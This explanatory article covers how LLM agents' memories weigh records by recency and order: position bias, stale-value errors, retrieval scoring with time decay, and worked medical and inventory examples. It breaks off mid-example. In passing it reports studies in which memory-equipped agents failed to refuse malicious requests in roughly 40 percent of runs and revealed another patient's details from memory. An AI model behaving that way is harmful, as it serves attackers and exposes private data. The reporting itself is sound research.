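# Sensitivity of LLM agents to the recency and order of records in their memory

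## What an agent's memory is and how order can change a decision

A large language model (LLM) produces text in response to text. An LLM agent is a program that uses the model's output to take actions, such as running a search, editing a file or sending a message, and returns the result to the model as input for the next step. Many agents also have a memory, a store of records from earlier work that they consult when they decide. These records can include notes, measurements, user preferences and lessons from past tasks. An agent is sensitive to recency and order if it tends to reach different decisions from the same records when they arrive, enter the store or are shown to the model in a different order. In the extreme case, one late record outweighs everything before it, and an attacker who can plant that record can steer the decision. Agents also fail in the opposite way, by continuing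 to use an old value after the world has changed.

### The memory loop

*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the model itself is stateless, meaning that nothing from one call carries over to the next unless the surrounding program supplies it again. The model makes each decision using its trained weights and its context window. *Context windows*, in Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, defines the window as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. Most current Claude models have a window of one million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), though accuracy and recall fall as the window fills. When a conversation outgrows the window, the program can drop the oldest turns first or replace them with a summary, so a record's age affects whether the model sees it and in what form.

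An external memory sits outside the context window and survives between sessions. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes one stored as a directory of files. The model asks to view, create, edit or delete a file, and the developer's application carries out the request. One documented edit replaces the line "Favorite color: blue" with "Favorite color: green", so the line no longer records the old value. Other agents keep their records in a database, a graph or an index searchable by similarity of meaning. These memories do not change the model's weights. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) states formally that such memory affects behaviour only through what the agent retrieves from it.

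A record therefore passes through a loop. The agent writes it after some event; the store retains it, or merges, rewrites or drops it; a search retrieves it when a related decision comes up; and the model reads it in the prompt along with the task. With $y_t$ for the agent's action at step $t$, the two equations that Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, uses for this loop are

$$y_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t\big)$$

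$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t,\; x_t,\; y_t,\; o_t,\; r_t)$$

The first equation gives the action. It depends on the current input $x_t$ (such as a user's message or a tool's output), on what the retrieval function $R$ finds in the memory $M_t$ for that input, and on the agent's goals $g_t$. The policy $\pi_\theta$, which turns these into an action, is usually the prompted model with weights $\theta$. The second equation gives the next state of the memory from the old state, the input, the action, the feedback $o_t$ from the environment and any reward signal $r_t$. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, split the update $U$ into formation, which turns raw events into candidate records, and evolution, which fits the candidates into the store and may merge duplicates, settle conflicts or discard what looks useless. Luo and colleagues also distinguish the whole store from the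 part retrieved for a decision. A record can be in the store and play no role in a decision if it isn't retrieved.

The order of records can affect the decision at each of these points. The update takes records one at a time, so the memory after two records is $U(U(M, x_1), x_2)$, which may not equal $U(U(M, x_2), x_1)$. The two are equal if the update adds a number to a running total. If it edits a line in a file, the later edit replaces the earlier one. Retrieval may favour recent records, and the model reads the retrieved records as a sequence, so it can give a different answer when the same sentences appear in a different order.

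Order can also have a slower effect. The agent's actions determine what it writes next, as Du points out, so an early record can affect which later records exist. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) gives one measure of the size of such effects, for an agent that learns to manage its memory as it works. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text simulation, task order contributed a spread of 1.8 to the scores, compared with 1.1 from randomness in the model's output. The spread from task order is modest relative to scores of about 60 to 68 percent, but rerunning the agent on a single fixed order would not reveal it.

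### Event time, arrival order and prompt position

"The latest record" can mean the record of the most recent event (event time), the record that reached the memory system last (arrival order), or the record that appears last in the text the model reads when it decides (prompt position).

Long before LLM agents existed, database research distinguished the time when a fact is valid from the time when a database records it. *Deterministic Temporal Reconciliation for Effective-Dated Identity Lifecycle Events* (2026) traces this distinction to a taxonomy by Snodgrass and Ahn. The SQL standard adopted both times in 2011, and systems for streaming data have their own methods for handling input that arrives late or out of order. Work on agent memory has borrowed the idea under various names. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) stamps every stored turn with an "event time" and an "ingested-at" time.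 *LEDGER* (2026) defines a valid time and a recording time but treats them as equal in its own system, which is harmless as long as people report things when they happen.

Hospital laboratory results become available some time after the sample is collected. HL7's *Resource Observation*, a page of the FHIR standard for exchanging health data, provides an "effective" time for each result, which for a patient's sample is usually when it was collected, and an "issued" time, when the result became available to providers. Both fields are optional. The hospital research database MIMIC also keeps two times for each laboratory result, and its table documentation, *labevents*, notes that the first is usually much earlier than the second. An older MIMIC description of the same kind of data gives a laboratory turnaround of 4 to 12 hours and attaches only the collection time to each result. Replaying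 those records in timestamp order will give an agent results hours before the clinicians had them.

Suppose a laboratory finds a dangerously high potassium level of 6.1 in blood drawn at 08:00 and files the result at 14:00. At 10:00 a nurse notes that treatment to lower the potassium has begun. At 12:00 a bedside device reads a normal 4.8. At 14:05 an agent searches its memory for the patient's potassium, and the search, which ranks records by similarity to the question, puts the two measurements ahead of the nurse's note.

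| Record | Event time | Arrival order | Prompt position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory potassium, 6.1 | 1st (08:00) | 3rd (14:00) | 2nd |
| Nurse's note on treatment | 2nd (10:00) | 1st (10:00) | 3rd |
| Bedside potassium, 4.8 | 3rd (12:00) | 2nd (12:00) | 1st |

The last record is different in each column. An agent that relies on the last record to arrive will treat a potassium of 6.1 that treatment has already brought down. An agent that relies on the last record in its prompt will use the nurse's note, which contains no potassium value. The 4.8 comes last only when the records are sorted by event time, which the agent can do only if someone stored that time.

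### Order invariance, recency and primacy

Order invariance is the property that reordering the same records leaves the decision unchanged. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RoutePrism*, a method for tracing order effects in agent memory, give a notation that makes this exact. Slightly simplified, it is

$$M = \mathrm{Build}(B; \pi), \qquad C = \mathrm{Expose}(M, q), \qquad y \sim A(\cdot \mid C, q)$$

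Here $B$ is a fixed pool of records, $\pi$ is the order in which the system processes them (not the policy above), $q$ is a question, $C$ is the text the model sees, and $y$ is its answer. The wavy sign means that the model samples its answer from a distribution, so two runs can differ even with the same records in the same order. A system is order-invariant when the distribution of answers is the same for every $\pi$.

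This randomness can make the effect of order look larger than it is. Suppose an agent answers "yes" 90 percent of the time with the records in one order and 60 percent of the time in the reverse order. Two answers, one drawn from each order, will disagree 42 percent of the time. But two answers drawn from the same order will also disagree, 33 percent of the time on average across the two orders. Xu and colleagues subtract the second figure from the first, which leaves the 9 percentage points due to order. In general, this difference equals half the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of answer probabilities, so it is zero exactly when the distributions match.

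An agent shows a recency effect when it gives later records more weight than their content warrants, and a primacy effect when it does the same with earlier records. If reordering the records changes the agent's answer, order influenced the decision, but whether that influence was a mistake depends on how much weight each record should have had.

### Ten estimates and three rules

Take ten estimates of some risk, nine of them 0.2 and one 0.9, and an agent that raises an alarm when its overall estimate passes 0.5. It could combine them by using the last value, by taking the plain mean, or by keeping a running average, which stores a single number and moves it part of the way towards each new record:

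$$M_t = (1-a)\,M_{t-1} + a\,x_t$$

$M_t$ is now the memory just after record $t$, the fraction $a$ sets how far each record moves it, and the average starts at the first value, $M_1 = x_1$. With $a = 0.5$ the results are these:

| Rule | 0.9 comes last | 0.9 comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Use the last value | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Plain mean | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Running average, $a = 0.5$ | 0.55 | about 0.20 |

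Both columns contain the same records, but the alarm goes off in only one of them under the first and third rules.

To see where the running average gets its preference, put the formula for $M_{t-1}$ into the formula for $M_t$, and then do the same for $M_{t-2}$:

$$M_t = a\,x_t + a(1-a)\,x_{t-1} + a(1-a)^2\,x_{t-2} + \dots$$

A record $k$ steps back has weight $a(1-a)^k$, except the first record, which has no earlier average to blend with and so gets all the remaining weight, $(1-a)^{t-1}$. With $a = 0.5$, the weights from the most recent record backward are one half, one quarter, one eighth and so on, so the last three records have 87.5 percent of the total. Moving the 0.9 back one place lowers the result from 0.55 to 0.375, so one ordinary record after it is enough to cancel the alarm. If the 0.9 comes first, its weight is $0.5^9$, or 1 in 512.

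A smaller $a$ does not fix this. With $a = 0.1$ and the 0.9 in last place, the running average is 0.27, the same as the plain mean, so a tester who tried only that order would conclude that the rule weights all records equally. With the 0.9 in first place, the running average is 0.47, because the first record keeps a weight of $0.9^9$, about 0.39. The same formula now produces a primacy effect instead of a recency effect. If the memory also keeps a count and sets $a = 1/t$ at step $t$, the running average equals the plain mean at every step, in any order, so the problem is not that the memory stores the records as a single number.

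Some LLM agents' memory systems come close to the simpler rules, although the agents do not literally compute these averages. In one example from Xu and colleagues, a memory groups four conversation records as similar and keeps only the last to arrive. If the records are processed in their original order, the memory keeps a remark about later financial activities, but in reverse order it keeps the user's account of enjoying making a budget, which is what the question was about.

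### When order should count

Which row of the table is right depends on what the ten numbers represent. If ten doctors looked independently at the same scan and one of them gave 0.9, that doctor's report may deserve more weight for reasons such as better training or a sharper copy of the image, but not because it came in last. If the numbers are ten hourly readings from one patient, a final 0.9 may mean that the patient is getting worse, which a mean of 0.27 would not show.

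The order of records should affect an agent's decision when a later record reports a change in the world, but not when it only adds evidence about a state that stayed the same. If someone moves house, for example, their new address is correct even if nine older records list the previous one. An agent that chose the address by majority would be order-invariant, but it would send a parcel to the old address. "Make the agent ignore order" is therefore poor general advice.

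An agent can follow real changes without depending on the order in which records happen to arrive if each record's content includes the event time. The rule "Use the address with the latest event time" gives the same answer whatever order the records arrive in and wherever they appear in the prompt. The rule still needs some care. *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026), on the evaluation of agent memory, has a test case in which the memory first receives a March 2025 document recording a customer's choice of computing platform, then a January document evaluating the candidates. The memory should not overwrite the decision with the older evaluation, but it should add the evaluation's reasons to the decision, because discarding them would lose why the customer rejected the alternatives.

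Order also matters in conversation, since a reply makes sense only after its question. Liu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Order Matters for Agentic Memory*, tested how much a memory benefits from preserving that order. They built two tree-structured memories, one that keeps the order of the conversation and one that groups remarks by topic, then rebuilt both after swapping 30 percent of randomly selected pairs of turns. Across three benchmarks, accuracy fell by 10 to 14 percentage points with the ordered tree and by 2 to 5 with the topical one. The ordered tree was 0.6 to 3.6 points more accurate than the topical tree on intact conversations, but 4.5 to 8.7 points less accurate on scrambled ones. Random swaps disrupt order more crudely than filing a laboratory result late, so these figures do not apply directly to hospitals. They do suggest that errors in order reduce accuracy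 more when a memory relies on order.

Deciding which case applies is harder than the address example suggests. Xu and colleagues sorted the 589 questions of a personal-assistant benchmark into 146 about exchangeable facts, where order should be irrelevant, 238 about updates over time, and 205 others. They then had a language model read the 146 cases twice, independently, and judge whether reordering the records could alter the intended answer. The model judged that it could not in 70 cases on one reading and 77 on the other, with 63 in common. On a third reading, the same model reached that judgment in only 25 cases. The first two readings disagreed on a question about sorting coins because of the word "anymore". In one, the model took the question to be about a particular experience, and in the other, about a preference that had changed.

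## How a model reads several records of the same fact

When an agent's memory holds several records of the same fact, a search often puts more than one of them in the prompt, and the model has to work out which is current. It does this mainly through attention, the operation inside the model that moves information from one part of a text to another.

### Attention and prompt position

A model processes its prompt in layers. In each layer, every token produces three lists of numbers. The query describes what the token is looking for, the key describes what it offers to other tokens, and the third list holds the content it passes on. (Engineers call this third list the "value", which has nothing to do with the value of a fact.) To update a token, the layer compares its query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and each comparison gives a score. It then turns the scores $s_1, s_2,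 \dots$ into weights that add up to one,

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_\ell e^{s_\ell}}$$

and mixes the contents in those proportions. Each layer has many attention heads, which do this side by side with different learned weights. In the hospital example, the potassium results 6.1 and 4.8 both match a question about potassium, so their scores will be close unless their wording or position separates them.

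Many models encode position by rotating each query and key through angles that grow with the token's place in the text, so the attention score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. This encoding alone does not guarantee that a later record gets more attention. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models use updated facts, gives a small counterexample using a head with a single rotation that repeats every ten positions. If the current value is one position before the question and an old value is five positions before the question, the current value gets about six times as much attention as the old one. If both values are moved five positions further back, in the same order, the old value gets about six times as much attention as the current one. Real heads combine many rotations of different speeds, and training can teach a model to track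 order.

The structure of the network also gives the two ends of the prompt more influence. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first tokens feed into everything after them. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calculated how much each position influences the output of an untrained network. The first tokens have a large influence for this reason, and the last token does because each layer also carries a token's own state forward. The middle has very little. Training can weaken this pattern or add to it. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) summarises earlier findings that trained models put excess attention on the first few tokens, even when they carry no important meaning.

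### Position effects in older and newer models

Early studies found that position had large effects. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few labelled examples followed by a new case to label. The model tended to repeat whichever label came near the end, so three positive reviews followed by one negative review pushed it towards "negative". In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that document came first or last. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5's accuracy could drop by more than 20 percentage points when the document was in the middle. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites work in which some models are biased towards early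 text and others towards late text.

Li and colleagues ran the document test on newer models, using 20 documents and moving the right one between five positions. On English questions, the gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Some gaps were larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. Most models still did slightly better when the right document was at either end. When the DeepSeek models reasoned at length before answering, their accuracy varied less with position. Position therefore now matters little when a capable model has to find one relevant record among unrelated ones.

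Agent memory is a harder problem because several records can answer the same question. The other 19 documents in this test came at random from the same dataset, so most did not offer a competing answer. Reasoning helped more where documents did conflict. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with extended reasoning than without it. In 38 percent of them, the model without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting documents.

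### Many values of one fact

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested models on long streams of updates. Each stream repeatedly gave new values to 46 categories in mixed order, so "visual art" might be "Pollock", then "Basquiat", then "seascape". At the end, the model had to give the latest value for every category. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates per category, which ranged from 3 to 400. Most errors were earlier values from the right category. Accuracy still declined when Wang and Sun held input length constant, and telling the models to disregard earlier values helped only slightly.

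Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models streams of this kind and asked for either the first or the latest value in each category. All 39 were more accurate on the first value. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94 percent with 3 values per category to 3 percent with 300. Average accuracy on the first value was still 96 percent with 50 values per category, but fell to 25 percent with 300.

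This primacy effect varied widely between models. On a summary score with a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for latest ones, while Claude 4.5 Opus was nearly balanced, at 178 and 170. It is less clear whether model size helps. Wang and Sun found that larger models resist old values better, but Chattaraj and Raj found no reliable link. The latter study is weak evidence against a benefit from size, because its sizes for proprietary models are estimates and it lists GPT-5-nano with the same 2.5 trillion parameters as GPT-5.

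### What models answer when they miss an update

Guo and colleagues built a benchmark that records which value a model gives when it answers incorrectly. In the simplest task, the prompt reassigns one variable several times among unrelated lines and then asks for its current value. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was right 82 percent of the time with two old values in the prompt and 45 percent of the time with eight. It was nearly perfect on prompts of the same length without reassignments. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable.

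Recency still influenced which old value the model chose. When the prompt contained four old values and the model wrongly returned one of them, it chose the most recent 81 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance, and never chose the first. Chattaraj and Raj also found that models can return an old value instead of the current one, but in their study, where each category had only three values, the errors leaned towards the start of the stream.

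Larger models handle more updates before they fail. GPT-4o returned an old value on 7 of 50 prompts with 64 old values. In a separate test with 256 old identifiers, it returned an old one on 32 of 36 prompts, even when it wrote a sentence of reasoning first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reason at greater length, answered all 36 correctly.

To challenge stronger models, Guo and colleagues wrote warehouse and software-release logs in which 16 slots hold one item each and 2,048 operations move the items around. Operations marked as aborted or as sandbox trials do not take effect. The model receives the starting contents, the rules and the complete log, and must name the item in one slot at the end of the log. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, gave 13 wrong answers and ran out of output space on the other 9. When the prompt gave the final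 contents of the slots instead, both models answered all 40 correctly.

All 13 of Opus's wrong answers named an item that had once been in the slot, but this is weak evidence of a pull towards old records, because 16 items changed places hundreds of times and almost any wrong answer would have done the same. In one case that Guo and colleagues traced, Opus followed the item correctly back through 210 moves and then misread the next one, which looks more like a slip in a long calculation. Still, an agent can fail to work out the current state even with every relevant record in its prompt, and a correct record of that state would spare it the calculation.

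The models did much better when the updates did not form such a long chain. In 24 booking and scheduling scenarios, requirements changed over time and the model had to choose the best option under the latest ones. Four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, chose it on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts. Their other answers were missing, cut off or in the wrong format, so none clearly relied on an outdated requirement.

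### An old value near the question

A model can also become more likely to answer with an old value when a message late in the prompt repeats it. Guo and colleagues took 600 dialogues in which a user had changed a preference, and added a message in which the user names the old preference and explains that it is no longer current. In one version, this message came 20 to 32 messages before the question. In the other, it swapped places with a neutral message and came 2 to 8 messages before the question, so both versions contained the same messages. Moving the message later raised the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that gave the old value from 14.8 to 36.7 percent. GPT-4o never gave an old value in either version.

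That message is the latest mention of the preference by position in the prompt, but it makes explicit that the preference it names is out of date by event time. An agent could create the same situation by storing a note about a setting it no longer uses and placing that note last among the retrieved records.

The wording of the repeated mention had an even larger effect. In the original dialogues, the user was "still thinking about" the old option, which a reader could take as a change of mind. Qwen was right 12 percent of the time with that sentence near the question, and 62.5 percent of the time when the explicit wording replaced it. The effect of placement also varies between models and tasks. On a more varied set of 180 dialogues, moving the outdated mention closer to the question increased how often Qwen answered with the old value only from 22 to 28 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B showed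 no increase.

### How old values compete with the current one

Guo and colleagues illustrate the competition with a one-layer model that copies each value with a probability equal to its share of attention. Suppose that $k$ old values all have the score $s$ and that the current value's score is higher by $D$. The current value's share of the attention on these $k+1$ values is

$$\frac{e^{s+D}}{e^{s+D} + k\,e^{s}} = \frac{e^{D}}{e^{D}+k}$$

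With $D = 2$, this gives:

| Old values in the prompt | Share of the current value | Combined share of the old values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The current value's score is the same in every row. To keep half of the attention, the current value needs a lead $D$ equal to the natural logarithm of $k$, which is about 2.1 for 8 old values and 4.2 for 64. If the lead stays fixed, the current value's share of attention will shrink with every update, even though the value remains in the prompt.

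This cannot be the whole explanation. In the simple picture, the current value gets 7.4 times as much attention as any single old value, even when there are 64 of them. It would therefore still be the top-scoring output, which the models in these tests always chose. When a model answers wrongly, at least one old value has probably come close to the current one or overtaken it. Measurements from one attention head in Pythia-160M, a very small model, fit this. The current value led the strongest old value by 1.70 on average when the model answered correctly, and trailed it by 0.26 when the model gave an old value.

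### Information that the model holds but does not use

When a model answers with an old value, its internal state can still contain information about the current one. Guo and colleagues found this by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the current value from the model's internal state just before it answers. They tested the probe on dialogues that it had not seen in training. When Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value, the probe assigned the current value an average probability of 85 percent, out of 21 candidates, and the average for Llama-3.1-8B was 82 percent. Probes trained on shuffled labels assigned the current value only 3 to 6 percent. The probe's success does not prove that the model uses this information, because a probe learns its own way of reading the state.

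The evidence that attention causes the errors is stronger for some models than for others. In Qwen, after a correction for prompt length, the share of attention on old values was 19 percentage points higher when the model failed than when it succeeded. In Llama, the difference was about 1 point and could be zero. Conflicting updates shifted attention towards old values in all five models that had reliable controls, but the shift also occurred when the models answered correctly.

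Direct changes to the network provide better evidence. In Pythia-160M, removing the attention heads that promoted old values corrected 38 percent of the old-value errors, compared with 9 percent for random sets of heads of the same size. Another experiment replaced the update's attention key with the one from a similar dialogue that the model had handled correctly. This fixed 93 percent of failures when the question came right after the update, but only 9 percent when the rest of the conversation, including a later mention of the old value, came in between. A model can therefore process an update correctly and still answer wrongly because of later text.

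Guo and colleagues then tried to correct answers by redirecting attention, without changing the model's weights. A rule-based program finds the current and old values in the dialogue. It then adds $\beta$ to the attention scores of the current value and subtracts $\beta$ from those of the old values, in selected heads at the last position of the prompt. This raises the lead in the formula above from $D$ to $D + 2\beta$. With 64 old values and $D = 2$, a $\beta$ of 2 would raise the current value's share from 0.10 to 0.86.

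They compared this repair with a plain reminder, in which the program states the current value in a message just before the question. On 960 test dialogues, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | No help | Attention repair | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 95 | 99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 93 | 69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 89 | 65 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 81 | 98 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47 | 92 | 83 |
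| Qwen2.5-7B (fixed $\beta$) | 38 | 69 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (fixed $\beta$) | 41 | 42 | 99 |

For the first five models, the program adjusted $\beta$ to each dialogue. The repair preserved at least 98 percent of the answers that were already correct, and applying it to random positions in the prompt had almost no effect. These results are good evidence that attention to these particular records affects the answer. The repair is less convincing as a practical remedy because it requires knowing which value is current, and an agent with that information could often leave the old values out of the prompt. It also requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models do not have.

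The reminder gave the right value in the last message before the question, yet both Llama models still answered wrongly about a third of the time, so recency alone did not ensure a correct answer.

### Overreaction to the latest signal

An inventory problem produced the opposite behaviour. A newsvendor must decide how many units to order before knowing the demand, and unsold units are worthless. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) had GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B play 15 rounds at a time and reported the actual demand and profit to them after each round. In one condition, a unit costs 9 and sells for 12, and any demand from 1 to 300 is equally likely. Another unit is worth ordering only if it has at least a 75 percent chance of selling, so the best order is about 75 units. The prompt gives the range of demand, so the models have no reason to change their next order because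 of one round's demand.

The models changed their orders anyway. Liu and colleagues looked at the rounds that followed the largest quarter of forecast errors. In one condition, GPT-4o moved its order towards the last demand figure every time, GPT-4 did so 86 percent of the time and LLaMA-8B 69 percent. People in an earlier experiment did so 16.5 percent of the time. After one round of high demand, GPT-4o ordered 230 units when the best order was 75.

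Part of the gap between models and people arises because people left their orders unchanged in 72 percent of these rounds. When people did change an order, they moved it towards the last demand figure 58 percent of the time, still well below GPT-4o's 100 percent. But when the two cost conditions came in the other order, GPT-4o moved away from the last figure 83 percent of the time after the smallest errors. Liu and colleagues also report that the models anchored on the cost condition that came first. Their main evidence is that GPT-4 chased demand about as often after the costs changed as before, but a steady habit of chasing demand would produce the same result.

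Giving the model a clear rule seems to help. In a variant with demand between 901 and 1,200, the prompt included the formula for the best order, and GPT-4o's average orders came within about 0.1 percent of that order. All three models are now old, so these experiments don't show how strongly a current model would adjust its orders toward the last demand figure.

### Two conflicting records in either order

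In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) found that reversing the order of two conflicting records had no significant effect on agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the agents always followed the latest record, this should have reversed their behaviour. Each agent had one memory of success and one of failure at the same type of task. Han varied which memory was entered first, then sent the agent a malicious request of that type and counted how often it failed to refuse. It failed to refuse in 41.2 percent of runs when the memory of failure came last and in 43.8 percent when the memory of success came last, a difference well within chance ($p = 0.87$).

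With 80 runs for each order, the test could have missed an effect of 10 or even 15 points. It also varied the order in which records arrived, which may differ from their order in the prompt. Still, the result is evidence against a simple rule that the last record determines the answer.

### When the latest record wins and when old ones do

In the newsvendor experiments the model has to make a judgement, while in the update experiments it has to select one value from many that share a name. The newsvendor conditions favour the latest record. The latest demand figure arrives in a new message immediately before the request, no later message repeats an older figure, and unless the prompt includes the formula, the model has to decide how much one round should count. In the update experiments, the model is more likely to select an old value when there are many of them, when updates to other facts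 come in between, and when a later message repeats one of them. Extended reasoning helped newer models with long lists of simple updates, but it did not make them reliable on logs in which each change depends on earlier ones.

Guo and colleagues prove that a reader with no information about the order of records can find the latest value only by chance, so removing that information would not solve the problem. A single test will not reveal both weaknesses, because an agent could overreact to a surprising new record while its memory is nearly empty, then overlook a real change months later, when its memory holds dozens of older values for the same fact.

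## How retrieval scores favour recent records

The model can only consider records that a search has put in its prompt. *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) uses a search because an agent's full history can distract the model and did not fit in the context windows available at the time. The agents were characters in a simulated village, each with a running list of observations. The model was asked what one of them, a café worker named Isabella, was passionate about. When the prompt summarised all her experiences, the model gave a vague answer that mentioned collaborations and cleanliness. When the prompt contained only the relevant records, it gave a specific answer about making people feel welcome. Context windows are now far larger, but accuracy still falls as they fill.

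### Similarity search

Most agents search for records whose meaning is close to the current question. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a study of tampered search results, uses 384 numbers per text. If $\mathbf{e}_q$ is the vector of the question and $\mathbf{e}_d$ that of a record, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

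$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d) = \frac{\mathbf{e}_q \cdot \mathbf{e}_d}{\lVert\mathbf{e}_q\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}_d\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The program ranks the records by similarity and returns the top few.

The formula doesn't include time, so an old note can outrank a later correction if the old note is worded more like the question. The usual way to prevent this is to add a time term to the score.

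### The recency, importance and relevance score

Park and colleagues rank records by a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{rec}}\,\text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{imp}}\,\text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{rel}}\,\text{relevance}$$

Relevance is the cosine similarity above. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the record enters the memory, such as 2 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking someone on a date. Recency is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of hours in the simulation since the agent last retrieved the record. The program rescales each part so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, adds the three parts with all weights set to 1, and fills the prompt with records, starting from the highest score.

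*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of city travel, also adds recency and importance to its measure of how well a record matches.

Before rescaling, recency falls like this:

| Time since last retrieval | Recency |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.995 |
| 1 day | 0.89 |
| 1 week | 0.43 |
| 30 days | 0.03 |
| 60 days | 0.001 |

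The recency score halves about every 5.8 days, so today's records score much higher than last month's, but last month's score only slightly higher than those from the month before. If a fact changed 30 days ago and the agent has retrieved neither the old nor the new value since, the record of the current value scores less than 0.03 higher than a record twice as old.

A record's recency score resets each time the record is retrieved, so an old record can score higher than a new one. Suppose a customer's new address arrived yesterday, and an hour ago the agent looked up the old one for a delivery. The old address now has a recency of 0.995 and the new one 0.89. Each retrieval also makes the next one more likely, so a record in regular use can keep a high recency score for years. The recency term usually favours new records, but it can also help keep an outdated value in use.

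### A weak new record against a strong old one

Suppose a medical agent searches its memory for help in choosing an antibiotic. A note from 30 days ago records a severe penicillin allergy. A note from today says that the patient prefers liquid medicines. The agent has retrieved neither since storing them, and its memory goes back several months, so rescaling barely changes their recency. With invented but plausible values for the other two parts, the totals are:

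| Note | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total, all weights 1 | Total, recency weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy, 30 days old | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.73 | 1.72 |
| Liquid medicines, today | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

With equal weights, today's note ranks first although it is less important and less relevant. It scores 0.97 higher on recency and 0.7 lower on the other two parts combined, so it ranks first whenever the recency weight is above $0.7/0.97$, or about 0.72. The ranking does little harm if the prompt has room for both notes, but if there is room for only one, the model chooses an antibiotic without seeing the allergy.

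Rescaling makes the effect of time depend on the other records in the memory. If the allergy note were only a day old but still the oldest record, its recency of 0.89 would become 0. A gap of one day would lower its score slightly more than a gap of 30 days does in the table.

### Fixed windows and multipliers

Some agents skip the search and show the model the last $N$ records. This gives those records full weight and all others none, so the model would no longer see the allergy note after $N$ newer records, however important it was.

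A short window can also prevent harm. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared eight memory designs on simulated work for a medical practice and a university registrar. After every 200 interactions, they gave each agent the same 40 test requests. They counted an unsafe answer, such as one that revealed another patient's details, only if the unsafe content came from memory and the model answered safely without it. On requests chosen because they tended to cause trouble, the rate of these answers stayed at about 0.1 to 0.2 with a short recent window and reached about 0.3 to 0.5 with designs that searched more broadly. In one failure, an agent used an old postcode from its memory even though the current email thread contained the correction.

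The Generative Agents design was among the designs whose violation rate rose, so its recency term did not protect it as the short window did. It also writes summaries, which Al-Tawaha and colleagues associate with more violations. When they shuffled the interactions, the rates still rose as the memory grew, which suggests that the amount of stored content mattered more than its order. Their test measures the harm from records that a memory returns, but not the harm from useful records that a short window leaves out.

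OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer and keeps its memory in text files, does not use a record's age in its search scores by default. The code change *feat(memory): Add opt-in temporal decay for hybrid search scoring* added an option to multiply each record's score by a factor that halves with every 30 days of age. A record keeps 12.5 percent of its score after 90 days and 1.6 percent after 180.

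If a retrieval score adds recency to relevance, age can lower a record's score by at most the weight of the recency term, but a new record can rank highly with almost no relevance. If the score multiplies the two, an irrelevant record stays near zero however new it is, but age can reduce a perfect match's score to almost nothing.

Many systems first select a fixed number of records by similarity and only then adjust for time, so neither kind of time term can help a record that the first step leaves out. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) warns that a narrow first selection can discard the newest relevant item. A system can therefore strongly favour recent records in its final ranking and still return a stale value.

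### Decay fitted to the kind of fact

A person's blood pressure changes within hours, while a genetic mutation in a tumour may matter for years. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, therefore fits a separate rate of decay to each kind of fact. The method uses how often new records of a fact appear and how much its value changes between them to estimate a shelf life $\tau$, roughly how long a value lasts before a different one replaces it. In its simplest form, the score for a record of age $t$ is

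$$\text{score} = \mathrm{sim} \times e^{-(t/\tau)^{\kappa}}$$

With $\kappa = 1$, this is ordinary exponential decay. With $\kappa$ below 1, the longer a fact has lasted, the less likely it is to change soon. Karhade found values below 1 for nearly every kind of fact examined.

In a worked example, a clinician asks for the current status of a patient with melanoma, a skin cancer. The memory contains six records:

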